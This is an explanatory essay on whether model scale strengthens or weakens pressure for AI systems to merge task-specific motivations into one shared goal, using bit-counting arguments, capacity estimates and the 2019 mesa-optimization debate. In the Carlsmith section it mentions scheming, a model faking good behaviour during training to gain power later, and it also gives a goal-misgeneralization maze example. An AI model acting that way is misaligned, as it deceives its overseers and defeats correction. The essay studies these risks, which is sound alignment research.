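# Whether larger AI models are under more or less pressure to merge many task-specific motivations into one goal

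## Why a shared goal can be shorter than many rules, and what "scale" means

A neural network that learns many tasks can store what it has learned in at least two ways. It can hold separate rules, each of which works only on one task or a narrow family of tasks, or it can hold a shared goal, a single represented aim from which the right behaviour on each task follows. The two may produce the same behaviour on the training tasks but different behaviour on new ones, so AI safety researchers want to know which one training tends to produce and whether that changes as networks grow. The usual reason to expect a shared goal is that it can be shorter to describe than many rules. *Compression pressure* is whatever in training favours one shared mechanism over many separate ones because the shared one takes less to describe or store.

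A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers in that formula, which range from thousands in a small research network to billions in a large language model. Training usually starts from random values. A program runs the network on examples, computes a *loss* (a number for how wrong the outputs were), works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves every parameter a small step that way. Repeating this process, often for hundreds of thousands of steps, is called *gradient descent*. In its basic form, the loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that produce the same outputs by different internal means have the same loss.

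A model's *capacity* is the most information its parameters can store, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small language models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each string had 64 symbols from an alphabet of 2,048, which makes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the researchers added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, and Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got only about 0.8 for very small Transformers (the kind of network behind most language models). Capacity grows roughly in line with the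 parameter count, which matters more here than the exact number of bits per parameter.

A network is *overparameterized* when it has more than enough capacity to fit every training example exactly, which depends on the data as much as on the network. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that large language models in many cases are not overparameterized, though many image classifiers are. Rough arithmetic supports this. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model has about 0.002 bits of storage for each training token.

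### The compression argument

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when a trained network would itself be an optimizer, meaning a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Part of their answer is that some tasks need a very complicated policy, or mapping from situations to actions, while training procedures generally favor simpler learned algorithms. A network that searches is a compressed version of the policy it follows, because its parameters need only encode how to search, and the search works out the details when the network is used.

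Their examples are Go, chess and shogi, which have an enormous number of board positions. One strategy, looking ahead through possible moves with learned guesses about which are worth examining, does well across all of them. A classifier trained on random noise has no shared strategy to learn, because nothing in one example helps with the next. They also argue that variety is not strictly necessary. Writing out the correct path through a single maze turn by turn takes more bits the longer the maze is, while a general path-finding routine stays the same length. If the pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough, training on one long maze could produce a network that solves all mazes.

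Variety does the work in their second argument, which comes with a toy model. Suppose an environment has N different instances, each needing a completely distinct policy. Training has a total of P bits of *optimization power* to spend, where each bit halves the set of candidates still in play. It can spend them on tuning the network's behaviour instance by instance, or on building a search procedure that contributes x bits of its own each time the network runs. Building that procedure costs f(x). What is left over, P − f(x), has to stretch across all N instances, whereas the search can put its full x bits into whichever instance is at hand. The total for each instance is

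(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this largest. One more bit of search costs f′(x) bits of training effort, and spending those bits on tuning would have gained only f′(x)/N per instance. So, as long as P can pay for it, search is worth extending until f′(x) = N.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 instances, the best x is 5, so search supplies 5 of the roughly 1,000 bits each instance gets. With 100 instances, the best x is 50, so search supplies 50 of the 125 bits each instance gets. With 1,000 instances, all of P goes into search, and each instance gets 100 bits instead of the 10 it would get from tuning alone.

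Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes many questionable assumptions. The shakiest is probably that f(x) hardly depends on N. A useful search procedure needs knowledge of its domain. For example, a chess program can't search well if it can't recognize a good position. A more varied environment requires more of this knowledge, and if f grows with N, the advantage of search shrinks. A more basic limitation for the question of size is that the formula has no term for how big the network is. P stands for training effort, and size could enter only through an upper limit on x, which the paper mentions in a footnote.

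### A hundred tasks

The same trade-off is easier to see in bits of storage. Suppose a network has to learn 100 tasks. If each task needs a separate 300-bit rule, the rules take 30,000 bits in total. If a shared goal takes 5,000 bits to represent, plus 50 bits per task to work out how it applies, the total is 5,000 + 100 × 50 = 10,000 bits, a third as much.

With fewer than 20 tasks, the separate rules are shorter than the shared goal. For N tasks, the rules take 300N bits and the goal takes 5,000 + 50N bits. These are equal when 250N = 5,000, or N = 20. At 10 tasks, the rules take 3,000 bits and the goal takes 5,500.

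The break-even number of tasks is the length of the goal in bits divided by the bits it saves on each task, so it rises quickly as the saving shrinks. If applying the goal took 250 bits per task, break-even would move from 20 tasks to 100. If it took 300, the shared goal would save nothing and would never be shorter than the separate rules. The saving could realistically be small. An aim like "do what the user wants" gives very little information about how to fill in a particular tax form, so most of the 300 bits might still be needed.

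The tasks must also have something in common. The "shortest description" of an object is formally its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it in some fixed programming language. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) repeats the standard result that all but a tiny fraction of sequences of a given length have close to the maximum complexity, so no short program generates them. A hundred rules picked at random would almost certainly have no 10,000-bit summary. The paper also argues that real-world problems are very unlike random ones and share a lot of structure. That seems right for skills such as grammar or arithmetic, but it is less obvious for the motivations a network is rewarded for having.

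### A budget and a preference

Why would gradient descent end up with the 10,000-bit solution? There are two quite different possible reasons, and they respond differently to size.

Limited capacity can favor a shared goal. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 5,000 parameters holds 18,000 bits. If that is enough for only sixty separate rules, the network gets the other forty tasks wrong, while the shared goal covers all hundred. Training that lowers the loss will then push towards the shared goal even if nothing in it rewards brevity. Hubinger and colleagues say training has to "squeeze out" as much performance as it can from a given capacity. Morris and colleagues offer a similar idea as one possible explanation of why their models began to generalize once the data exceeded their capacity. A model that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples.

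A network twice as large has 10,000 parameters and a budget of 36,000 bits. Both solutions fit and get every task right, so the budget no longer determines which one the network learns.

The other possible reason is a preference for short descriptions that holds even when a model has plenty of capacity. Wilson distinguishes restriction biases, which rule solutions out, from soft inductive biases, which allow every solution but favour some. His running example is fitting a curve to points. One method allows only straight lines, while another allows a polynomial of very high order but penalises higher powers more steeply. If the points lie on a line, the second method also returns a line. Its freedom to fit more contorted curves does no harm here, because the penalty still applies.

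In neural networks, a preference for short solutions can be explicit, as with *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameter values. It can also be implicit in the architecture and training procedure, and this tendency to settle on simpler functions among those that fit equally well is called *simplicity bias*. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the blog version of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, lists explicit penalties, implicit bias and limited capacity as three forms of simplicity bias. Capacity is better treated separately here, because it is the only one of the three that adding parameters automatically loosens. A larger network's preference for short solutions could be weaker, unchanged or stronger, and counting bits cannot show which.

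Nor does it help to point out that short solutions are good ones. Wilson gives a bound under which, with high probability, the error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the description length K:

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 100,000 examples and δ at 5%, the extra term is about 0.19 for the 10,000-bit solution and 0.32 for the 30,000-bit one. So the shared goal has the better guarantee if training finds it, but the bound holds for whichever solution training finds and doesn't predict which one that will be.

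Song and Ye show that spare capacity alone does not make a network memorize. They trained small Transformers on division modulo a prime number, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. For the prime 113, storing the training answers one by one takes about 43,000 bits. Networks with capacity well above what their training set required still learned the general method directly. Only larger networks consistently memorized first and generalized later, a delay known as *grokking*. Song and Ye propose that this happens because the time needed to memorize drops faster than the time needed to generalize as networks grow. The result covers only one arithmetic task in tiny networks, but it suggests that which solution a network learns can depend on which one gradient descent finds first, as well as on which solutions fit within its capacity and which are short.

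### Three things called scale

"Larger model" can mean at least three changes, and the argument above gives a different answer for each.

The simplest meaning of "scale" is more parameters on fixed data, which certainly relaxes the capacity budget. This is also the setting of *double descent*, in which error on new data falls as a network grows, rises near the size at which the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) named the pattern, and *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found it in modern image and translation networks. According to *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026), its cause is still not well understood in general. For language models, *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*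 (Kim, Kotha and colleagues) found that adding parameters on fixed text led to overfitting under existing recipes. Once the regularization was tuned, with a best weight decay 30 times the usual strength, loss fell steadily as parameters increased. Engineers therefore set the explicit part of the preference for simple solutions, and they may set it differently for large models.

Developers more often increase parameters and data together. The best-known guide is the Chinchilla rule, which *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) explains as using about 20 tokens per parameter and growing both by the same factor. Under that rule, storage per token stays the same however big the model gets, at about 0.18 bits assuming 3.6 bits per parameter. In practice, data has grown faster than the rule recommends. *Open-weight models*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, reported in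 August 2025 that the ratio of training data to active parameters (those the network uses on any one token) had risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022 in models with downloadable weights. Recent ones had 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The storage in these models has therefore been shrinking relative to their training text.

The remaining sense of "scale" is more kinds of task, which is N in both calculations. N can rise with no change in parameters, and more data doesn't necessarily raise it, since a million further examples of the same 20 tasks leave N at 20. Hubinger and colleagues note that an environment can vary endlessly in its details and hardly at all in its broad features, so N depends on the level of detail at which one counts tasks.

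In the 100-task example, the answer depends heavily on which kind of growth "scale" refers to. All figures are in bits, at 3.6 bits per parameter, and exclude everything else the network has to store.

| Network and tasks | Capacity | Separate rules | Shared goal | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 parameters, 100 tasks | 18,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | Shared goal only |
| 10,000 parameters, same data | 36,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | Both |
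| 10,000 parameters, twice the examples of the same 100 tasks | 36,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | Both |
| 10,000 parameters, 200 tasks | 36,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 | Shared goal only |
| 5,000 parameters, 200 tasks | 18,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 | Shared goal only |

Doubling both parameters and data can therefore remove the budget pressure or leave it in place, depending on whether the new data adds new tasks. A small and a large commercial model usually differ in all of these ways at once, so a simple comparison between them is hard to interpret.

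### A shared method is not yet a shared goal

The bit-counting argument applies to any shared mechanism, whether or not that mechanism is a goal. Look-ahead search works for Go, chess and shogi, for example, even though each game defines winning differently. In the 100-task example, the 5,000 shared bits could encode a general planner, and the 50 bits per task could specify what counts as success on that task. The total would still be 10,000 bits and break-even would still be 20 tasks, but the network would have a hundred separate motivations. The argument leads to a shared goal only if the success criteria themselves have a common source that is short enough to be worth storing once. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything like this happens to the motivations of real models.

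Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure that we can expect it to have a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. They also warn against inferring a system's goals from its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle because somebody designed it to, but it does not search for anything.

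Even a shared goal may not be the one the designers intended. In another example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach the red thing" earn the same reward throughout training, and compression favours whichever is simpler to represent. An agent with the second goal would earn full reward in training but, in a maze with a blue door, would head for any red object instead.

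## The view that spare capacity weakens the pressure

If limited storage pushes a network towards a shared goal, adding parameters should reduce that pressure. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took roughly this position in 2019 while debating Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument. He thought that with enough capacity and training time, a very large set of learned heuristics, or rules of thumb, could play chess well. He also suspected that if an existing model did perform something like a tree search (working through possible moves and replies to see where they lead), a larger model trained the same way would not.

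In the compression argument, training favors search because it is a short way to encode a complicated policy. A network with plenty of room can store more of the policy directly, so it is under less pressure to use search. This sounds backwards because people tend to associate planning with bigger and more capable systems.

Search also uses computation. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, points out that a network does a fixed amount of work for each output. In his example, it can perform at most 50 steps in sequence, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. Any computation used to compare candidates is unavailable for running a better direct policy. Human programmers like search because it keeps programs short, and their time usually costs more than the computer's. Evolution also faced a limit on length, because everything it passed on had to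 fit in a genome. Vendrov sees no such bottleneck in gradient descent. He makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, where there are few good alternatives to search.

One participant in the 2019 debate offered as a counterexample a game in which two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string. After every turn, a scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string with a new one. The first player wins if the result after ten turns begins with a 1 in binary. No known rule of thumb helps, so a player has to try out the moves. Shah conceded the point and limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, which he said he did not yet know how to define. Capacity still matters in this game. If it starts from an empty string, only 1,023 positions require a move, so a player could play perfectly from a table with one bit for each. Such a table would not be feasible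 if the game started from a random string.

Shah also thought it plausible that trained systems would have broad capabilities, usable in fairly new domains, without being divided into a clean goal and separate capabilities that serve it. No single goal would then explain what such a system does outside training. He gave the example of people, who may set out to have a family and later decide to devote their lives to public service. He suspected that this messier design would also be more efficient, but he wasn't sure.

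Chess networks offer some evidence about search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found internal look-ahead in Leela, an open-source chess program, and Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced it up to seven moves ahead, with large differences between positions. So heuristics had not replaced look-ahead in that network. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors override look-ahead in a chess-playing network, so finding a search mechanism inside a network does not show that the search determines its moves. These studies examine existing networks and do not test Shah's conjecture about what a larger one would do after the same training.

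### How much a simpler goal saves

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) tried to estimate how much space a model would save by having a simpler goal. The report is about whether a model might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. One argument for expecting this is that many different goals could motivate such a model, including very simple ones, whereas a goal like "be honest and helpful" might be complicated.

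He supposes that a model has a trillion parameters, that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. That comes to 10 billion parameters divided by 10,000, or at most a million parameters per concept. A simpler goal that left out honesty and took a single parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model.

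Even that is too generous, because a capable model needs the concept of honesty anyway to make sense of people and text. The goal only has to direct behaviour towards that existing concept. Carlsmith describes this as a pointer, an instruction such as "go for that". Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, that could serve as goals. A 50-bit label can distinguish them all. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing at one concept rather than another takes at most about 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely on the pointer picture, and he expects the details to get tricky. Overall, he thinks the differences in simplicity may be quite small.

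These estimates compare one goal with another, but the question here is about one goal and many rules. To extend the pointer estimate to that case, suppose a model has a separate 50-bit pointer for each of 100 tasks. Together they take 5,000 bits, against 50 bits for one shared pointer. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the difference is about 1,400 parameters, or just over a billionth of a trillion-parameter model. A million separate pointers would take up about 0.0014% of the model. This estimate leaves out the capacity needed to recognize which task is at hand, but that would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

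Carlsmith finds one reason most compelling for expecting training to favour simplicity: a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other purposes, which should raise reward. If that is the mechanism, the pressure is only as strong as the benefit from the freed parameters. Freeing 1,400 parameters would make a large difference to a network that has 10,000, but probably not a noticeable one to a network that has a trillion.

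### Two small circuits before one large one

Training may also fail to produce the shared goal even where it is shorter. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a 2023 research write-up, describes gradient descent as greedy, taking the easiest available reduction in loss at each stage. Once training has reached a partial solution, refining that solution is usually easier than replacing it, even if the replacement would be simpler.

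The write-up compares two circuits (groups of parameters that together do one job) with a single larger one. Each small circuit needs 10 parameters set correctly and lowers the loss by itself. The large circuit needs 20 set correctly and does nothing until all of them are. The total complexity is the same, but guessing 10 parameters correctly twice is exponentially easier than guessing 20 at once. If each parameter had two possible settings, each small circuit would have 1,024 combinations to try, or 2,048 for the pair, and the large circuit would have 1,048,576.

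By the same arithmetic, a unified solution is easier to find than the pair only if it has fewer than 11 parameters. A single circuit of 11 parameters has 2,048 combinations, the same number as the pair. One of 12 parameters has 4,096, so it is twice as hard to find even though it is 40% shorter.

Gradient descent follows a slope rather than guessing, so a solution is easier to reach if its parts lower the loss before the whole is complete. In the 100-task example, a 300-bit rule starts to help as soon as it works on its one task. A 5,000-bit goal might not help until most of it is in place, in which case the model would learn the rules first. But a rough version of the goal, such as "do more or less what the user asked", might already help on all hundred tasks, and then the shared goal would be easier to reach than the rules. The argument is therefore strongest for goals that are useless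 in partial form, and I know of no general reason to expect goals to be like that.

The write-up tests its prediction on images that combine a handwritten digit with a background pattern. Each indicates the image's label, so a network could classify the images using either one. The network learned both methods, at comparable rates and in separate modules. Suppose each method recognizes 90% of images with near certainty and guesses on the rest, and suppose their hard cases are unrelated. Either method alone is about 91% accurate. Only 1% of images are hard for both, so using the two together cuts the loss about tenfold. A network with room for several overlapping methods can therefore gain by keeping them all.

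A second test fits this account less well. A small network trained on modular addition also built several redundant circuits, but two or three of them often formed at the same time, whereas a purely greedy process should have produced them one at a time.

In this argument, network size matters once circuits start to use up the available parameters. New circuits may overwrite old ones in an underparameterized network, while a larger network can keep the early, shallow solutions and add to them. That supports the spare-capacity view, although neither test compared networks of different sizes.

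Song and Ye did vary size, and they measured how spare capacity affects the speed of memorization. They trained small networks on random labels and found that the number of passes through the data depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

passes ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f)

Data that would fill half of a network's capacity takes about 3,100 passes to store. In a network twice as large, the same data fills a quarter of the capacity and takes about 190 passes. Doubling the network again reduces this to about 50. Spare capacity therefore makes separate storage much faster, and the bit-counting argument does not account for this training time. More data has the opposite effect. On the largest arithmetic datasets, none of the network sizes tested memorized before generalizing in all ten runs.

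### The hundred tasks in a larger network

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter shows how much room a larger network has for separate rules. In the 100-task example, the rules take 30,000 bits and the shared goal takes 10,000.

| | 10,000 parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 36,000 bits | 3.6 billion bits |
| Share taken by 100 separate rules | 83% | 0.0008% |
| Share taken by the shared goal | 28% | 0.0003% |
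| Share the goal would free | 56% | 0.0006% |
| Most tasks that separate rules could cover | 120 | 12 million |

The budget doesn't force either network to use the goal, but the small one is still under strong pressure to, because doing so would free over half its capacity for anything else that lowers the loss. In the large network, the same saving is only one part in 180,000 of its capacity.

The 3.6 figure comes mostly from networks with fewer than 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with a billion is an extrapolation. It also varies somewhat with conditions, but by far too little to close a gap of five orders of magnitude. Morris and colleagues found that storing each parameter at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) got 3.95 bits when they trained every parameter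 of a small language model. They got between 2 and 3.4 bits for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Adapters on the layers that process each position in the text stored about 50% more than equally large ones on the attention layers, which move information between positions.

### Pretraining has no room to spare

A real billion-parameter model has far more to store than a hundred rules. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training for most language models, a network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that such text contains around 1 bit of information per token, an upper bound on what a model would need to store to memorize it. At that rate, the text for the model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens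 holds about 500 times as much information as the model can store.

A different estimate makes a model's capacity and the information in its training text look evenly matched, because it counts about 30 bits per parameter, roughly the space a parameter takes up on disk. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) assumes that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, has about a trillion parameters and was trained on about ten trillion tokens of text. That gives about 3 bits of capacity per token, close to the 3 bits the paper estimates each token supplies for most of training. With the measured 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store only about 0.36 bits per token, about an eighth of what the text supplies.

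Morris and colleagues trained models on real text and found that once the models reached their storage capacity and began to generalize, they stored less information about individual passages. The researchers also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and tested whether they could complete it. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage. Models trained on large ones completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so their correct completions came from general patterns. This is good evidence that a full network shares information between examples. However, the researchers filled the models by adding text, which also adds variety, so the storage limit may not fully explain the result.

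Shah himself doubted that spare capacity would matter much in practice. Evan Hubinger's post *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) drew conclusions from how networks behave once they can fit all their training data. Shah replied that he expected powerful AI systems to be "severely underparameterized", so how networks behave beyond that point wouldn't matter. He added that humans are surely underparameterized too and should still count as optimizers. This is compatible with his conjecture about tree search, which concerns what would happen if developers enlarged a model and kept the training the same. In the later reply, he was in effect predicting that the data will outgrow the models.

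He has been right about pretraining so far. Vendrov's description of modern deep networks as massively overparameterized does not fit large language models during pretraining, so the premise of the spare-capacity view does not hold for the largest part of training.

Even in a full network, the pressure to replace any particular set of rules may be weak. Each freed bit helps, but only by as much as its next-best use reduces the network's error. If the 8-billion-parameter model replaced the hundred rules with the shared goal, it would free 20,000 bits. Using them to memorize text would remove 20,000 bits of error out of 15 trillion, or about one part in 750 million. Using them to store a pattern that recurs throughout the text could reduce error much more. Still, Carlsmith's point about proportion holds even when a model is completely full.

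### Reinforcement learning supplies few bits

Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text, including text by people with many different motives. Developers shape the resulting model's behavior mainly in later stages. In one of these, *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is an *episode*.

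Thinking Machines Lab argues that policy gradients, a common family of training methods, supply about 1 bit of information per episode, because the training signal shows only whether the attempt went better or worse than expected. This limit does not depend on the model's size. In one of the lab's experiments, 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits. The model had 8 billion parameters and, at 3.6 bits per parameter, could store about 90,000 times as much. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, went through 5.3 million episodes. At the same rate, 1.5 million parameters could hold all the information from those episodes.

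| Stage | Information supplied | Capacity of 8 billion parameters | Supply relative to capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | About 15 trillion bits | 29 billion bits | About 500 times as much |
| Reinforcement learning on 320,000 attempts | At most 320,000 bits | 29 billion bits | About 1/90,000 |

The spare-capacity view is most plausible for reinforcement learning, the stage that matters most for motivations. Although the network already stores what it learned earlier, it would have to overwrite only a tiny fraction of that to learn a separate way of earning reward on every task. Larger networks may also have less interference between tasks, which would remove another reason to merge task-specific motivations.

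The shortage of information has a second effect that works against the view. Training cannot teach a network 30,000 bits of rules from scratch with 10,000 bits of reward. In the 100-task example, 10,000 successes and failures could just about specify the shared goal, but only a third of the separate rules. Adding parameters does not raise this limit.

The limit is tighter in some training runs than in others. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training could supply at most 5.3 million bits, in principle enough for more than 17,000 rules of 300 bits each. Real runs supply less than the maximum, since an episode provides a full bit only when the model succeeds about half the time. For a given amount of computation, longer tasks make the limit tighter. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens for long chains of reasoning, and less than 1 bit per million tokens for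 software tasks that take a person an hour or more. Partial credit could raise these figures.

The same piece nevertheless suggests, as a hypothesis, that reinforcement learning produces less general systems than pretraining does. It cites DeepMind's early game-playing work, which yielded a method for training specialists, including an agent that was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe. If that pattern holds for language models, little information would mean fewer skills, each confined to what developers trained, and no pressure towards a common goal. However, those specialists had not been pretrained on text.

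### What networks store when they have room

In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, a network used little of its spare capacity to store details specific to its training examples. They trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on three-digit addition, once with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, and once with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers of its own. Both reached about 94% accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could have held more than 4 million bits.

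The researchers also planted secrets in another task's training data, such as a random two-digit code for a made-up user. The model stored 92% of the information in these codes when trained with supervised fine-tuning. It stored none when trained with reinforcement learning, because it almost never guessed the right code and so almost never earned reward for it.

These results weaken the inference that a network with room for separate rules will learn them. Both methods left nearly all of the adapter's capacity unused, and reinforcement learning mostly strengthened answers that the model could already give. The motivations a model has after pretraining are therefore important, because reinforcement learning can strengthen either many separate habits that earn reward or one general disposition that earns reward everywhere. The experiment used synthetic tasks and one model with half a billion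 parameters, so it can't show whether the balance between separate habits and a general disposition shifts with size.

Reward models are closer to the subject of motivations. They learn from human choices between pairs of responses and then supply the scores for reinforcement learning. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on two datasets with about 58,000 and 137,000 such pairs. Each choice carries at most 1 bit, so a model with a billion parameters had far more capacity than it needed to store them all. To measure memorization, they trained models on 25 subsets of the data and compared how well the models predicted a choice when it was in the training data and when it was not.

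The reward models learned shortcuts specific to each dataset. In one, they relied on stylistic traces of which AI system had written a response. In the other, they memorized the choices of a group of users recruited in a separate wave. Much of what they memorized was easy pairs, where people strongly preferred one response. This looks like the collection of local rules that the spare-capacity view predicts. Yet the models also applied a few crude rules too widely, such as favouring responses that complied with the request, and they did well on most pairs whether or not they had trained on them. Verhoeven and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated a reduced version of the study with a larger model from the same family, which gives no sign that extra capacity made the rules more fragmented.

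### Larger models need smaller changes

Developers can measure how much a model has to change to learn something new by limiting how many parameters training may adjust. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method, adds a product of two thin matrices to each large matrix in the model and trains only the thin ones. Thinking Machines Lab found that the smallest version of LoRA, with 3 million parameters, matched training all 8 billion of the model's parameters in reinforcement learning on maths. But in supervised training, small versions fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity.

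*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further. Its method fixes a set of random adjustments to the model's matrices and trains only a few numbers that control how strongly each adjustment applies, with many layers sharing the same numbers. Reinforcement learning on 13 such numbers raised a 7.6-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school maths problems from 76% to 91%, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83%. The researchers suggest that training on demonstrations makes the model absorb all their details, relevant or not, whereas training on reward reinforces what matters for success.

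Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each make 208 bits, less than a single 300-bit rule in the 100-task example. An update that small can't contain separate instructions for thousands of problems, so it has to adjust something the model already uses across them. The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge from pretraining and only its style had to change, for example towards longer answers. The result is evidence against the idea that a network with spare capacity will fill it with separate rules. But it covers only one kind of task, and a shared style of working is very different from a shared goal.

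The more relevant finding is that larger Qwen models needed fewer adjusted parameters, in absolute terms, than smaller ones to get within 5% of the performance of full training. But this evidence covers only maths, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many adjusted parameters for the same performance.

If the trend holds more widely, every new behaviour takes fewer bits to add to a large model, including separate rules. Suppose a larger model already contains most of what each of the hundred rules requires, so that a rule takes 60 bits instead of 300, while applying the shared goal still takes 50 bits per task. Sharing now saves only 10 bits per task, so a 5,000-bit goal would need 500 tasks to make up for its own length, instead of 20. But pretraining might also have supplied the concept behind the goal. If specifying the goal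 then takes only 50 bits, the number of tasks needed drops to 5.

Changes that take fewer bits could therefore move the break-even point in either direction, depending on whether pretraining saves more bits on the rules or on the goal. Either way, the totals are a few thousand bits in a model that can store billions, so a shortage of space could hardly determine which one the model learns. Any strong pressure towards the shared goal would have to come from a preference for short solutions that operates even when space is plentiful.

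## The view that scale strengthens the pressure

There are two arguments that growth should push models harder towards goals shared across tasks. Evan Hubinger, who led the paper that made the compression argument, based the first on double descent. It applies to networks that grow while their training data stays the same. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, set out the second in 2024 without endorsing it. It is about intelligence rather than size. The idea is that smarter systems store their knowledge in a more compressed form, so their goals should become simpler too.

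### Larger networks as simpler ones

Training is supposed to favour search and shared goals because they are short. In a 2019 post, Hubinger called it a myth that shortness stops mattering when a network has room for long solutions. He had heard people argue that very large datasets should swamp any preference the training process has, because in Bayesian statistics prior beliefs matter less as evidence accumulates.

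In double descent, among networks that all fit the same training data exactly, the larger ones make fewer errors on new data. Since they fit the training data equally well, the gain has to come from which perfect fit training produces. The gain appears even without an explicit penalty such as weight decay, so Hubinger attributes it to the architecture and gradient descent. If these roughly favor simpler functions, the larger network has learned the simpler function, and compressed policies remain likely however big networks get.

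Hubinger uses "simpler" to mean that a network has a shorter description once the noise in its parameters is removed. He calls the length of that description "essential complexity", though he had no way of measuring it. A larger network has more parameters, and he doesn't think the full set would have a shorter description either, because it contains a lot of noise.

Hubinger also limits the claim to networks that have reached zero training error on a fixed dataset. Before that point, extra parameters can make what a network learns more complex. When a reader asked whether a person's concept of a dog should then be simpler than an image classifier's, he replied that it is probably more complicated, because a brain learns from far more data. Language models in pretraining are in a similar position to the brain, since they never come close to fitting all their text. His inference therefore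 applies mainly to later training on small amounts of data. The spare-capacity view, which makes the opposite prediction, is also most plausible there.

Hubinger sketched how a larger network could end up with a simpler function. Suppose training picks whichever available solution has the lowest total of bits needed to describe it and bits needed to correct its errors. As the network grows, more solutions become available. The numbers here are invented:

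| Network | Best available solution | Description | Remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Crude rule | 100 bits | 900 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Medium | Contorted exact fit | 800 bits | 0 | 800 bits |
| Large | Neat exact fit | 300 bits | 0 | 300 bits |

The total falls from small to medium because the fit improves, although the contorted solution may do worse on new data. It falls again from medium to large because the description gets shorter, while the fit can't improve any further. Hubinger calls these stages a "likelihood descent" and a "prior descent".

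Rohin Shah pointed out that this works only if the smaller network could not represent the best solution, since training would otherwise have chosen it already. Hubinger agreed that this was his model. The condition is hard to meet in the 100-task example, where the shared goal takes 10,000 bits and the separate rules take 30,000. A network that can hold the rules can generally hold the goal too, so a larger network would have to make the goal easier for gradient descent to find. Hubinger does think that larger models tend to be better at finding simple solutions, but double descent on its own doesn't establish this for solutions that a smaller network could also represent.

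### Running the inference backwards

Hubinger argued from double descent that larger models are simpler. Shah was more confident that larger models are more complex than he was in the premises of that argument, so he concluded that "something crazy" was going on in double descent. He accepted that double descent occurs in some situations but did not accept that it occurs in the vast majority of realistic ones. Another commenter noted that it disappears when engineers stop training early.

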